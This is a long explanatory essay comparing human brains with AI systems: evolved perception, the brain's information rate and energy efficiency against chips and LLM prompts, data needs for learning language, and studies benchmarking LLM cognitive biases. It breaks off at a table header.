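The animal in the second row recognises 01 and 11 exactly, which gives it two bits of information half the time. The other half of the time, it knows only that the state is 00 or 10, which gives it one bit, so it has 1.5 bits on average. When it has to name the first digit, it answers correctly for 01 and 11 but has to give the same answer for 00 and 10, which is wrong for one of them. It therefore scores only 75%. The one-bit animal scores 100% because it distinguishes states by their first digit.

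But the one-bit animal does no better than chance on the other two questions. The animal in the third row also has 1.5 bits and gets the first question right every time, so the second animal does worse because it lacks the right distinction, not because it has an extra half bit. As Shtraukh-Adamsky and colleagues point out, adding distinctions to those an animal already has cannot lower its best possible accuracy unless the extra information uses resources.

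Suppose a correct answer adds 1 to the net value for the animal and each bit it perceives subtracts 0.1. If the animal faces only the first question, the simple perception is better, because one bit gives a net value of 0.9 and two bits give 0.8. If it faces all three questions equally often, the full perception is better, because one bit gives an average accuracy of 67% and a net value of about 0.57, while two bits still give 0.8.

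Real animals face many tasks, as when a monkey has to find fruit, avoid predators, climb trees, choose mates and keep track of other monkeys. Berke and colleagues (2022) simulated evolution with several tasks and senses that couldn't be retuned for each one. Dalla Riva reports that the fittest simulated animals had veridical perception. In 2012, Hoffman and his colleague Manish Singh had conjectured that a perceptual system serving many purposes would not become more truthful, but they said the question would stay open until someone studied detailed mathematical models.

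Dalla Riva provides such a model. It assumes that an animal perceives the world in the same way whatever it is doing, although it can respond differently in each task. For every pair of states, the model calculates D, the average squared difference between their values across all the animal's tasks. If two states with probabilities a and b look the same to the animal, its expected squared error in judging their values rises by:

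ab / (a + b) × D

Suppose two plants look alike, and each accounts for a quarter of what an animal encounters. On 99% of its tasks, such as hiding, the plants are equally useful. On the other 1%, when it wants to eat one, their values differ by 1. D is then 0.01 × 1² = 0.01, and confusing the plants adds only 0.125 × 0.01 = 0.00125 to the error. If one is deadly, so that their values differ by 20, D is 0.01 × 20² = 4, and the added error is 0.5. A distinction can therefore matter a lot even if the animal rarely uses it.

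Dalla Riva proves that an animal with enough perceptual capacity perceives best when it distinguishes all the states whose differences matter for its tasks. It loses nothing by confusing states whose differences don't matter. If its capacity is limited, it should keep the distinctions that reduce its error most. As its tasks become more varied, the number of distinctions worth keeping can grow but never shrinks. An evolving population settles on the best way of perceiving that mutations allow it to reach.

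With a single task, a perception tuned to fitness can win in the model, as Hoffman argues. The two sides get different results largely because they assume different numbers of tasks for one perceptual system. The proof about the best representation doesn't depend on biology, so it also applies to an artificial neural network that has to use one fixed representation for many tasks.

The assumption of fixed perception matters because separate interfaces for separate tasks become more plausible if hunger or attention can change how something looks to an animal. Dalla Riva's result also doesn't require perceptions to resemble the world. An animal that saw ripe fruit as blue and unripe fruit as red would do just as well as one with the colours reversed. Hoffman could still be right that the world is very different from how it looks, even though people's perceptions preserve many real distinctions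 in it.

### From tigers to atoms

These results mainly support the reliability of everyday, practical beliefs. Natural selection could often act against people who were wrong about where a cliff was, which plants were poisonous or whether someone was angry. There was much less selection against mistakes about atoms or distant galaxies, as Lieder and Griffiths's view of resource rationality also implies.

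Vlerick and Broadbent, in *Evolution and Epistemic Justification* (2015), warn against moving too quickly from everyday beliefs to scientific ones. They agree that Plantinga hasn't shown that evolved minds are unreliable about everything, but this doesn't prove that people are reliable about any particular subject. Defending science on the grounds that trustworthy evolved minds produced it is also circular, since the evidence that minds evolved comes from science.

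They propose checking beliefs one subject at a time, using the philosopher Peter Lipton's test of whether people would have noticed if the belief were false. A straight stick looks bent in water. Human eyes evolved without a correction for this, but a person can discover the mistake by running her finger along the stick or taking it out. She can find errors in her eyesight without having perfect eyesight, as long as she has several sources of information that don't all share the same error.

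Boudry and Vlerick describe science as a much larger version of this. Microscopes and telescopes detect things people can't see, written records preserve more than anyone can remember, and mathematics lets people draw conclusions they could never reach by intuition. Scientists also build on each other's work and look for mistakes in it, using the human talent for criticising someone else's argument. Many independent pieces of imperfect evidence can make a conclusion far more reliable than any one of them. This undermines Plantinga's assumption that if people's basic abilities are shaky, everything they build on them must be shaky too.

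The theory of evolution is itself a good example. People tend to think of each species as having a fixed essence, and to assume that anything that works as well as an eye must have had a designer. Darwin's theory contradicts both intuitions. Biologists accepted it anyway because fossils, comparisons of living species and later genetics supported it.

Metaphysics has fewer ways to catch mistakes. If two theories about the ultimate nature of reality predict the same observations, no observation can show which is wrong. People can still use argument to find contradictions and hidden assumptions, but several consistent theories may survive. Boudry and Vlerick suggest that Plantinga's doubts are a greater problem for belief in God than for belief in evolution, because belief in God fits human intuitions about purpose and design. This could explain why people would believe in God even if there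 were none, but it doesn't show that there is none.

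## How efficient is the brain in bits, energy and data?

A human brain runs on about 20 watts, or some 400 kilocalories a day. Whether it uses that energy well depends on how its output is measured, since it looks extremely slow by some measures and close to the best that physics allows by others.

### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that people act on about 10 bits of information a second, enough to pick one option from 1,024.

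Their main example is a skilled typist who copies a handwritten page at 120 words a minute. That is two words a second, or ten characters a second if a word has five characters. If all 26 letters and the space were equally likely, each character would carry log₂(27) = 4.75 bits. But English is so predictable that readers can often guess the next letter. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated in 1951 that a character carries only about 1 bit. The typist's rate is therefore:

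2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s

Meister told The Transmitter that a typist could produce any one of about 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second. How hard she hits each key doesn't count, because it doesn't change the text.

Very different activities give similar rates:

| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits (1,467 digits in 5 minutes) | 4.9 |
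| Top-level Tetris | about 7 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded (65 bits in 5.5 seconds) | 11.8 |
| Memorising a shuffled pack of cards (226 bits in 12.74 seconds) | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Recognising objects | 30–50 |

The information rate of speech is hard to estimate. One study of 17 languages found 39 bits a second, but that figure ignores much of the redundancy in language. An estimate based on words is only about 13 bits a second, according to *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison Between Animal Communications and Human Spoken Language* (2025).

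The senses can take in far more information than people act on. Each eye has about 6 million cones, its colour-sensitive cells, and each cone can transmit about 270 bits a second, which makes 1.6 billion bits a second in total. By this count, people act on roughly one bit in every hundred million. The retina compresses the signal at least tenfold, so the gap is narrower at the optic nerve, which carries at most about 100 million bits a second.

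The brain can discard nearly all the information it receives without wasting it, because tasks often require discarding information. AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, reduced a picture of 1.2 million bits to one of 1,000 labels, which is about 10 bits, and keeping the rest would not have made it better at recognizing images.

Bits per second also don't measure how hard or how good a decision is. A chess player who spends five minutes choosing among 32 legal moves produces 5 bits in 300 seconds, or about 0.02 bits a second. The typist is 600 times as fast by this measure, though the chess player is probably thinking harder. At one bit per character, an LLM that writes 100 four-character tokens (pieces of text) a second produces about 400 bits a second, 40 times the typist's rate, whether or not the text is true.

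### What the figure leaves out

Zheng and Meister argue that many people feel they take in far more than 10 bits a second because they have the illusion of seeing a whole scene in sharp detail. People see sharply only near the centre of their gaze, but the rest seems sharp too because they can look anywhere they like. Even extraordinary feats of memory fit the estimate. One artist draws entire cities after a helicopter flight. If he correctly remembered 1,000 buildings, each in one of 1,000 styles, he would have taken in about 10,000 bits in 45 minutes, or about 4 bits a second.

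The brain might also learn from sights that people never consciously notice. Zheng and Meister consider experiments in which researchers raised kittens among vertical stripes, and the kittens' visual cortex partly reorganised to match. Edges in the natural world run at all angles across 180 degrees, but the kittens saw only a range of about 40 degrees. Learning that narrower range takes log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits. This calculation covers only the statistics of edges, and a child who grows used to thousands of faces and voices may absorb much more.

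The most serious objection is that the brain could process information at much higher rates in unconscious control of the body, such as walking. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei raised this objection, though he called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" (Case Western Reserve University, 2025). He and J. Andrew Pruszynski pursued it in a reply published later that year, *The Brain Works at More than 10 Bits per Second*.

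Paradromics, which makes brain implants and so has a commercial interest in the question, has roughly calculated how much information it takes to describe a person's posture. It takes 14 groups of joints, gives each ten possible positions, and records them ten times a second, which comes to 14 × log₂(10) × 10, or about 465 bits a second. That is too high, because joints move together and a knee's position can largely be predicted from where it was a tenth of a second earlier. Allowing for predictability cuts the information in English text nearly fivefold, and a similar cut here would still leave about 100 bits a second.

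Zheng and Meister count only differences that matter for the task. This works well for a typist, whose exact finger movements don't matter as long as she hits the right keys. But when someone walks across ice, a slight movement of the ankle can decide whether she falls, so by their own rule many small corrections should count.

Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, explains how both sides can be right. Someone solving a Rubik's cube chooses only a few face turns a second. Her spinal cord, practised habits, sense of touch and the cube's own mechanism handle the rest. The figure of 10 bits a second measures the choices. Jiang adds that all the measurements come from people using ordinary bodies and tools, so they don't rule out faster planning inside the head.

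The slow stream is the relevant one for comparing reasoning, because people weigh evidence and choose between plans deliberately, at about the speed they talk.

### Why so slow?

Zheng and Meister reject the idea that neurons are simply poor components. A single neuron in the cortex can transmit about 10 bits a second, as much as a whole person does, and they find little evidence that the brain keeps spare copies of its cells. Simple decisions also seem to need few neurons, since a realistic model of one kind of decision used only 2,000 simulated ones. A fruit fly navigates, courts and fights with fewer than 200,000 neurons, and the human prefrontal cortex, which is involved in planning, has enough for 5,000 flies.

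People can't think many thoughts at once. Even chess grandmasters examine one line of play at a time. Meister told Scientific American that the discrepancy would be smaller if people could have 1,000 thoughts in parallel, each at 10 bits a second, and that almost nothing is known about why they can't.

Evolutionary history may explain why people think about one thing at a time. The earliest nervous systems probably steered small sea creatures towards food, and an animal that can be in only one place needs to choose only one direction. If abstract thought reuses that machinery, it may have inherited the restriction. Our ancestors' surroundings also changed slowly enough that they could survive on 10 bits a second. Neither point explains what all the neurons are for. Zheng and Meister speculate that many of them switch information between brief subtasks, since even making tea involves 45 of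 these. Software didn't evolve this way, and developers can run thousands of copies of an LLM side by side.

### The least energy a bit can need

Physics sets a minimum energy for some computations. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing one bit must release at least this much heat:

E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature in kelvins. After an erasure, a memory cell holds 0 whether it held 0 or 1 before. That difference can't vanish under the laws of physics, so it passes into the random motion of the surroundings as heat.

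At body temperature, 310 kelvins, the *Landauer limit* is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 310 × 0.693, or about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit erased. According to *Does a label survive the loop?* (2026), a brain that used all its 20 watts to erase bits at this limit could erase 6.7 × 10²¹ bits a second. That is about 78 billion a second for each neuron.

How close the brain comes to the minimum energy depends on how many erasures its work requires. Suppose it needs one erasure each time a signal crosses a *synapse*, a junction between two neurons. If 10¹⁴ synapses each pass one signal every two seconds, the brain would need 5 × 10¹³ erasures a second and would be using over a hundred million times the minimum energy.

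### Is the brain close to the limit?

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, argued in the post *Brain Efficiency* (2022) that the brain is probably within about a factor of ten of the practical limit for its size. Yudkowsky had put the gap at a factor of about a million. The dispute matters to forecasters because, if brains are already near the limit, an AI system couldn't become vastly more powerful just by redesigning its hardware to waste less energy.

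Cannell's argument has three parts, the first of which concerns reliability. A switch that uses only the Landauer energy, about 0.02 electronvolts, ends up in the wrong state almost half the time. He puts the energy for a reliable bit at about 1 electronvolt (1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules), some fifty times as much.

The second part concerns wiring. Brains and computer chips both consist mostly of connections, and ordinary wires lose energy along their whole length. He estimates that signalling needs between 0.1 and 1 watt, based on the length of the brain's wiring and the rate at which it carries signals.

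The third part is about the synapse, which in his account stores a connection's strength, multiplies the incoming signal by that strength, and adjusts the strength as the brain learns. It does this by moving charged particles, and because each particle behaves randomly, a precise result needs many of them. For the most precise synapses he assumes the equivalent of an 8-bit multiplication, which comes to another 0.1 to 1 watt for the whole brain. Since he puts the brain's actual power at about 10 watts, the brain can't be wasting very much.

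*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, a 2023 rebuttal by a physicist writing as DaemonicSigil, disputes each part of the argument. Storing a bit reliably may take more than the Landauer energy, but a machine can recover most of that energy when it erases the bit, so only the Landauer energy has to turn into heat. Moving a bit has no minimum energy. A hard drive drifting through space, for example, carries its data any distance without using energy. A designer also doesn't have to use large numbers of charged particles to multiply. Cannell's figures imply about 6,000 electronvolts for an 8-bit multiplication, while a digital version has to erase at most 16 bits, which requires less than 16 × 0.02 = 0.32 electronvolts, so the choice of method alone accounts for a factor of nearly 20,000.

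In the comments, Cannell replied that he had meant conventional computers, which turn the energy of each bit into heat and use ordinary wires. He accepted that he should say "limits for conventional computation" more consistently. Recovering the energy of each bit requires a *reversible computer*, which avoids erasing its intermediate results. Few people have tried to build one. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Michael Frank* (2020), Frank, one of the main researchers in the field, estimated that reversible computing had received tens of millions of dollars over several decades, compared with trillions for ordinary computing.

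Another reader's post, *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*, drew a simpler objection. A signal crossing one synapse involves about 10,000 neurotransmitter molecules and thousands of ions, which the cell then has to pump back, and that seems far above the minimum energy for one operation. Cannell answered that it would be very wasteful if the synapse only passed on a single bit, but that synapses also store, multiply and learn, which takes more work.

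The two sides disagree about what counts as one operation and which kinds of computer to allow, so their estimates could differ by several factors of ten even if they agreed on every measurement of the brain.

The same ambiguity appears in the scientific literature. *Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain* treats each new pattern of voltage in the brain's neurons as erasing the one before. By that count, the minimum power needed is 2.37 watts, compared with the roughly 3 watts the brain uses for computing and communication, an efficiency of 79%. The paper calls this only a rough reference, and the estimate assumes that every detail of the voltage is useful information. *Brain activity and cognition* reviews measurements in blowflies that instead count the information the fly's visual system conveys. There, one bit takes about 10,000 molecules of ATP, the fuel of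 living cells. At roughly 10⁻¹⁹ joules a molecule, that is over 300,000 times the Landauer limit.

Physicists who advised Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI research, also doubted that the brain is close to the minimum energy its information processing requires. In *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020), Riedel noted that the nerve signal that makes a leg kick uses far more energy than its few bits require.

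Cannell's narrower claim, that brains make good use of their materials, is easier to defend. Scientific American's *Faster, Smaller, Better* reports that axons, the fibres that carry signals between neurons, may already be about as small as they can get. Cannell also suggests that slow neurons save energy, since a brain with the same circuits running a thousand times faster would need about 10,000 watts and would overheat. But an efficient synapse can still do unnecessary work. Developers often remove a large share of an artificial network's connections with little effect on its answers, and the same might be possible in a brain.

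### How much computing does a brain do?

To compare a brain with a computer chip, we have to translate what neurons do into arithmetic. Joseph Carlsmith made the most thorough attempt in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for Open Philanthropy. One of his methods starts with the 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals that cross synapses each second. If imitating the effect of each signal takes 1 to 100 arithmetic operations, imitating the whole brain takes 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second.

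Carlsmith compared several methods and thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations a second would be enough to match the brain's abilities, given the right software. He put the chance that it would take more than 10²¹ at under 10%. Older estimates fall in the same range. *Artificial Stupidity* cites one of about 10¹⁴, extrapolated from the computing power robots need to detect edges, and Bostrom's upper figure of about 10¹⁷.

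If every operation erases at least one bit, the Landauer limit caps a 20-watt brain at 6.7 × 10²¹ operations a second. The physicist David Wolpert expected this to be a large overestimate, according to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020). Jared Kaplan, another physicist, told Open Philanthropy that it was like capping the number of fraudulent votes in a US election at the population of the world, but he still found the limit useful because it rules out the most extreme claims about how much a brain computes.

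Nvidia's H100, a chip that many developers have used to train LLMs, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers and draws up to 700 watts. The winner on energy depends entirely on where in Carlsmith's range the brain falls:

| Brain's computation, operations per second | Operations per joule, brain | Operations per joule, H100 | More efficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 5 × 10¹¹ | 1.4 × 10¹² | Chip, by about 3 times |
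| 10¹⁵ | 5 × 10¹³ | 1.4 × 10¹² | Brain, by about 35 times |
| 10¹⁷ | 5 × 10¹⁵ | 1.4 × 10¹² | Brain, by about 3,500 times |

Newer chips do better than the H100, but not by enough to close the gap in the bottom two rows. Memory and data movement are also bottlenecks. By Cannell's estimate, a 2021 chip could do a brain-sized network's calculations fast enough but had less than a thousandth of the memory needed to hold its connections, so a developer would need about 1,000 chips and would use most of the energy to move data.

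### Energy per task

A fairer comparison gives a person and a machine the same job and measures the energy each uses. In August 2025 Google estimated that the median text prompt to its Gemini apps used 0.24 watt-hours. The estimate includes the AI chips, the computers around them, spare machines on standby and the data centre's cooling, but not the training of the model. This is 864 joules, enough to run a 20-watt brain for about 43 seconds.

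The general rule is that a machine uses less energy than a brain when:

machine's energy in watt-hours < 20 × hours the person would need

A person who knows the capital of Australia can name it in about a second, and her brain uses far less energy than the prompt. If she spends an hour writing a one-page summary, her brain uses 20 watt-hours, over eighty times as much as the prompt. This comparison assumes that the two do the work equally well, and it counts only the brain. A whole body uses about 100 watts, which lowers the break-even point from 43 seconds to about 9.

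A median prompt is short, though, and energy use rises steeply with the length of the text. Josh You of Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in February 2025 that an ordinary ChatGPT question used about 0.3 watt-hours, one with 10,000 tokens of input about 2.5, and one with 100,000 tokens about 40. Forty watt-hours would run a brain for two hours, and the model uses most of it to process the input.

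AI agents work through long tasks by calling a model again and again, so their energy use can add up. Suppose an agent makes 100 calls at 3 watt-hours each to fix a fault in a large program. It uses 300 watt-hours, as much as a brain uses in 15 hours. If a programmer could do the job in an eight-hour day, her brain would use only 160 watt-hours, but her computer and screen, at 50 watts, would use another 400. The agent would therefore use less energy than her total of 560 watt-hours, but if it needed three attempts it would use more, at 900.

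A commenter on the prize thread pointed out that a machine using 1,000 times as much power as a brain could still be cheap to run. It would draw 20 kilowatts, which at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour costs $2 an hour, far less than most people's wages. Cannell replied that efficiency still matters for robots, which must carry their power supply. It would also matter at a very large scale, since he estimated that all the power the world produces could run only about 250 million such machines.

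### Energy for training

A person also takes years to train, and a 20-watt brain uses about 3,500 kilowatt-hours between birth and age 20. Meta reported that training Llama 3.1 405B, its largest LLM of 2024, took 30.84 million hours of H100 chip time. At 700 watts per chip, that is about 21.6 million kilowatt-hours, not counting cooling or failed experiments. The same energy would run about 6,200 brains from birth to age 20.

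But developers train a model once and can then copy it. If the finished model answers 100 billion prompts, training adds 0.22 watt-hours to each, which nearly doubles Google's figure for a median prompt. If it answers only a billion, training adds 22 watt-hours to each, far more than answering the prompt uses. Training one human worker therefore takes much less energy than training a model, but a model can use less energy when it replaces many thousands of workers.

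### How many words does a learner need?

The brain learns language from far less data than large language models do. Children hear between 2 and 7 million words a year, so most have heard fewer than 100 million by the time they are 13. Llama 3.1 learned from over 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words, which is more than 100,000 times as many.

Part of this gap comes from how developers train models rather than from what neural networks can do. Since 2023, a group of language researchers has run the BabyLM Challenge, in which teams train models on no more than 100 million words, or 10 million in a stricter version. The text includes a lot of transcribed speech and children's books. The tests cover simple understanding and grammar, such as choosing the correct sentence from a nearly identical pair.

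Alex Warstadt and colleagues reported that in the first year, the winning models did better on these tests than models that had learned from trillions of words. Many teams tried giving the model easy text first and harder text later, as parents do, but this mostly didn't help. The best entry in 2024 was trained both to predict the next word and to fill in missing ones. The organisers also found that entries that used more computing power tended to score higher.

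That last result is hard to compare with a child's learning, because the best models in the early contests had trained on the same text many times, in some cases hundreds, while a child hears most sentences once. The organisers therefore limited each model to ten passes through its text for 2025. BabyLM models also learn little besides language. A model trained on 100 million words can tell good grammar from bad, but it can't explain chemistry or write useful software. Much of the text used to train large LLMs goes into knowledge of that kind, and no child learns all of it either.

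The brain may also learn from fewer words because it has so many connections. It has about 10¹⁴ synapses and learns from fewer than 10⁸ words, which gives it over a million synapses per word. Llama 3.1 has 405 billion weights and was trained on about 27 words per weight. Kaplan and his colleagues found in 2020 that larger models learn more from each example, but it is unclear how far that pattern extends towards the brain. Zheng and Meister calculate that the brain's synapses could store about 5 × 10¹⁴ bits, while a person who learned 10 bits a second nonstop for 100 years would take in only 3 × 10¹⁰ bits. Cook (2026) notes in *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons, and cell fate* that this surplus leaves room for massive redundancy.

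### Do the senses and evolution count as training data?

Children learn from what they see as well as from words. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks, argued in 2024 that a four-year-old has received more data than the largest LLMs. The child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun estimates that the optic nerves carry about 20 million bytes a second. That makes roughly 10¹⁵ bytes, about 50 times as much as the 2 × 10¹³ bytes of text in a large training set.

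By Zheng and Meister's measure, the same child has taken in at most 10 bits a second, or about 6 × 10⁸ bits in total. The training text, at 1 bit per character, comes to about 4 × 10¹³ bits, nearly 70,000 times as much. So the child has had far more data than the machine if one measures the signal in the optic nerve, but far less if one measures what a person can use.

Vision may not help much with learning language. Children born blind learn to talk, and by most accounts they learn well. In the 2024 BabyLM contest, teams could train models on pictures as well as words, but none of the models trained on both beat the organisers' basic models. Sight may matter much more for learning how objects move and break, which text conveys poorly.

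Evolution's contribution is harder to measure. Hundreds of millions of years of selection have shaped a baby's brain before she learns anything, and some of what she needs for learning language may be innate. But she inherits that design through her genome, which has about 3 billion letters at 2 bits each, or 0.75 gigabytes, while the weights of Llama 3.1 take up about 810 gigabytes. The genome is therefore too small to hold anything like a trained model's store of facts, though it could carry a good learning method, much as engineers give an LLM its architecture and training algorithm before training it on any text.

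If evolution counts as part of a child's training, it should also count as part of an LLM's, because evolved brains designed the LLM and wrote nearly all of its training text. Children need far fewer words than LLMs if we leave evolution out for both and compare only what a newborn brain and an untrained network need to experience. No one has a sensible way to add up everything it took to produce a competent speaker from nothing.

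### Who leads on which measure

In this table, "undefined" means that the answer changes with an assumption that no measurement has settled.

| Measure | Brain | Machine | Who leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of deliberate output | About 10 bits a second | About 400 for an LLM writing 100 tokens a second | Machines |
| Energy for a quick question | 20 joules for one second's thought | 864 joules for a median Gemini prompt | Brain |
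| Energy for an hour's writing | 20 watt-hours | 0.24 watt-hours if one median prompt does the job | Machines, if the quality is equal |
| Energy for a long agent task | 160 watt-hours for an eight-hour day | 300 watt-hours in the example | Undefined: depends on retries and on the person's equipment |
| Energy to train one worker | 3,500 kilowatt-hours to age 20 | 21.6 million kilowatt-hours for Llama 3.1 405B | Brain for one worker, machines for many thousands |
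| Words needed to learn a language | Under 100 million by age 13 | About 11 trillion for Llama 3.1; 100 million for BabyLM models that learn mainly grammar | Brain |
| All data, with the senses and evolution | From 6 × 10⁸ bits to 10¹⁵ bytes by age four, without evolution | About 2 × 10¹³ bytes of text | Undefined: depends on where one measures |
| Operations per joule | 5 × 10¹¹ to 5 × 10¹⁵ | 1.4 × 10¹² for an H100 | Undefined: depends on what a synapse does |
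| Closeness to the Landauer limit | From 79% to less than a hundred-millionth | Far from it for current chips | Undefined for the brain: depends on what counts as an erasure |

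## How rational are today's AI systems compared with people?

Researchers can compare AI systems with people using psychologists' questions, mathematical checks on how beliefs change, and forecasts of real events. A model can do well on one kind of test and badly on another. Many published results cover models that developers have since replaced, and only some of the studies include human data.

### Belief questions and preference questions

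An experimenter gives someone $1,000, then offers a choice between another $500 for certain and a 50% chance of another $1,000. Most people take the $500. In a second version, she gets $2,000 and must choose between losing $500 for certain and a 50% chance of losing $1,000. Most people now gamble. But in both versions, the safe option leaves her with $1,500 and the gamble leaves her with either $1,000 or $2,000. Someone who maximised the expected utility of her final wealth wouldn't switch.

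Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, put this problem and 15 other classic questions to twelve LLMs, asking each question 100 times. Six questions were about preferences and ten were about beliefs, such as whether the model ignores base rates. The researchers compared the models' answers with the rational answer and with the one most people had given in the original experiments. The table counts the questions on which more than half of a model's answers fell into the category shown:

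| Model | Preference questions answered as people do (out of 6) | Belief questions answered rationally (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3 | 8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4 | 8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5 | 10 |
| Llama 3 70B | 3 | 5 |

These models date from 2023 and 2024. Within each family, larger and newer models tended to be more rational about beliefs and more human-like about preferences. Gemini 1.0 Pro, for example, answered only two of the ten belief questions correctly, while its successor got all ten right. Claude 2 gave human-like answers to one preference question, and Claude 3 Opus did so for four. Bini and colleagues suspect that training on human approval causes the trend toward human-like preferences, but they didn't test this.

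The study's standard for rational preferences is stricter than expected utility theory's. In the gambling problem, the study counts an answer as rational only if the model takes the safe option both times. A person who enjoys risk could maximise her expected utility by gambling both times, but the study would class her answer as neither rational nor human-like.

The belief results also depend on the task. When the researchers showed models a chart of a fluctuating quantity and asked for its next value, the large models estimated fairly accurately how long its ups and downs tend to last. Smaller models overestimated this, as people do, and so did the large models when they had to predict five steps ahead. More information about the process that generated the numbers made even the large models' short-range forecasts worse, though it doesn't affect people's.

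Attempts to correct the biases had little success. Telling a model to think of itself as a rational investor who uses expected utility raised the share of rational answers by about 4 percentage points on preference questions and 3 on belief questions. On three questions about gains, losses and risk, adding a four-step guide to calculating expected utility didn't help. When the researchers instead gave the models a summary of the human biases and told them to avoid these biases, the share of rational answers fell by about 29 percentage points, possibly because the summary prompted the typical human answer.

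### Scoring models against people

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran a broader set of tests in *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models*. They gave LLMs questionnaires, puzzles and games from six fields and scored the results against published human averages.

One question describes a study of 995 nurses and 5 doctors. John, a randomly chosen participant, is 34, lives in a fancy neighbourhood, follows politics and invests a lot of time in his career. Is he more likely to be a nurse or a doctor? Without the description, the odds are 199 to 1 in favour of nurse. John is more likely to be a doctor only if the description is more than 199 times as common among doctors as among nurses, which it surely isn't.

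The stronger models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek V2.5, showed less bias than people on most decision problems of this kind. They showed more bias on a few, including those that test the tendency to rate oneself above average. People also did better than the models on tests of inductive, deductive and causal reasoning, so the models' lower bias didn't reflect a general superiority in logic.

Only one model scored higher than people in games, 0.78 against 0.72. But Zhou and colleagues measured rationality in games by how closely play matched the strategies game theory predicts for selfish players, so a model could lose points for cooperating. Some of the other scores come from asking a model whether it agrees with statements such as "I frequently examine my feelings". Its answers show how it describes itself, which may have little to do with how it reasons.

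### Puzzles that models have already read

The most famous bias questions appear in textbooks, articles and websites, usually with the answer and an explanation. An LLM was probably trained on many copies of the Linda problem. If it answers correctly, it may be applying the rules of probability or repeating a memorized answer. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that memorization could inflate the scores they report.

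People who have taken a psychology course have the same advantage as a model that has already seen the questions and answers, but the original experiments mostly tested people who hadn't seen them. Comparing those people's results with the model's is therefore not a fair test of which is more rational.

According to *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026), the latest commercial models no longer make the classic errors on the well-known tests. The paper also describes earlier research on OpenAI's models from GPT-1 to GPT-4, which found that errors became rarer as the models grew and that GPT-4 answered more than 90% of the questions correctly. Either better reasoning or better memory could explain this trend.

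Researchers can distinguish reasoning from reliance on familiar wording by changing details that shouldn't matter. *A Peek into Token Bias* (Bowen Jiang and colleagues, 2024) found that superficial changes, such as renaming Linda, could affect whether models of that time solved the Linda problem. A different name wouldn't affect the answer of someone who understood why a conjunction can't be more probable than one of its parts.

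Another approach is to use less familiar questions. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, gave seven models 30 management scenarios covering six biases. Each scenario came in two versions that differed only in something irrelevant, such as an arbitrary number mentioned before the model had to make an estimate. People's estimates tend to move towards such a number, which psychologists call *anchoring*. For each scenario, he calculated:

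s = k × (average answer with the irrelevant detail − average answer without it) / (n − 1)

Here n is the number of options on the answer scale, and k is 1 or −1, chosen so that a positive score means the model's answers shifted in the same direction as people's do. An unbiased model would score 0. If a model's average answer on an 11-point scale is 4 without a high anchor and 7 with one, its score is 3/10 = 0.3.

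Anchoring was strong and in the same direction as in people. But for four of the other five biases, all seven models tended to move in the opposite direction from people. With only five scenarios per bias, this reversal was statistically reliable only for framing, the effect of describing the same outcome as a gain or a loss. The models may have recognised a textbook trick and overcorrected. Either way, a model that moves in the opposite direction is still influenced by an irrelevant detail, and a test that looks only for human errors would miss this.

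*CogBias* (2026) uses "bias" for model behaviour that resembles human bias, without claiming that the causes are the same. It finds that these biases have identifiable traces in a model's internal activity, and that changing this activity can partly reduce the biases. Because the causes may differ, a method that reduces a bias in people may not work on models, and vice versa.

### Does thinking longer help?

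Many recent LLMs write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, which helps a lot with mathematics and programming. Psychologists have long thought that slow, deliberate thought lets people override intuitive mistakes. Kraishan tested whether reasoning before answering also reduces bias in LLMs, by comparing models that do this with versions that answer immediately.

In all four model families, the reasoning version was slightly more biased than the non-reasoning version, by an average of 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, though the difference could easily be due to chance. Bias also didn't reliably fall as models used more tokens to think.

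The experiment covered only short reasoning, though. When Kraishan raised the limit on GPT-5.1's reasoning from 1,024 tokens to 8,192, the model still used about 117. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 620 tokens at the highest limit. We can therefore infer little from the results about models that work on a problem for hours.

A simple instruction may reduce anchoring more than extra thinking does. When Kraishan asked the models to restate every number in the question before answering, anchoring fell in all five scenarios that tested for it. With so few scenarios, the result just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057). If it replicates, it would suggest that the models can discount an irrelevant number but don't do so unprompted.

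### Bias in the search for evidence

Real decisions often require searching for evidence first. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) tested ten models, some from 2026, on this kind of task. They used a program to generate 1,000 small worlds, each with its own fictional names, relationships and documents. Because the facts were new, the models couldn't have learned the answers in training. The models had to search the documents, decide which ones to open, and answer a question.

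In one experiment, the first page of results always contained the same three documents: one supporting the right answer, one supporting a wrong answer, and one neutral. The researchers changed only whether the document supporting the right answer came before or after the one supporting the wrong answer. In another, they gave each model a record of ten earlier steps that had made no progress and checked whether it would try a different approach. They compared this with an equally long record of neutral work. In the third, the user suggested a wrong answer at the start.

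The table gives some of the results in percentage points:

| Model | Increase in wrong answers when the wrong document comes first | Drop in changing approach after dead ends | Drop in accuracy after a wrong suggestion |
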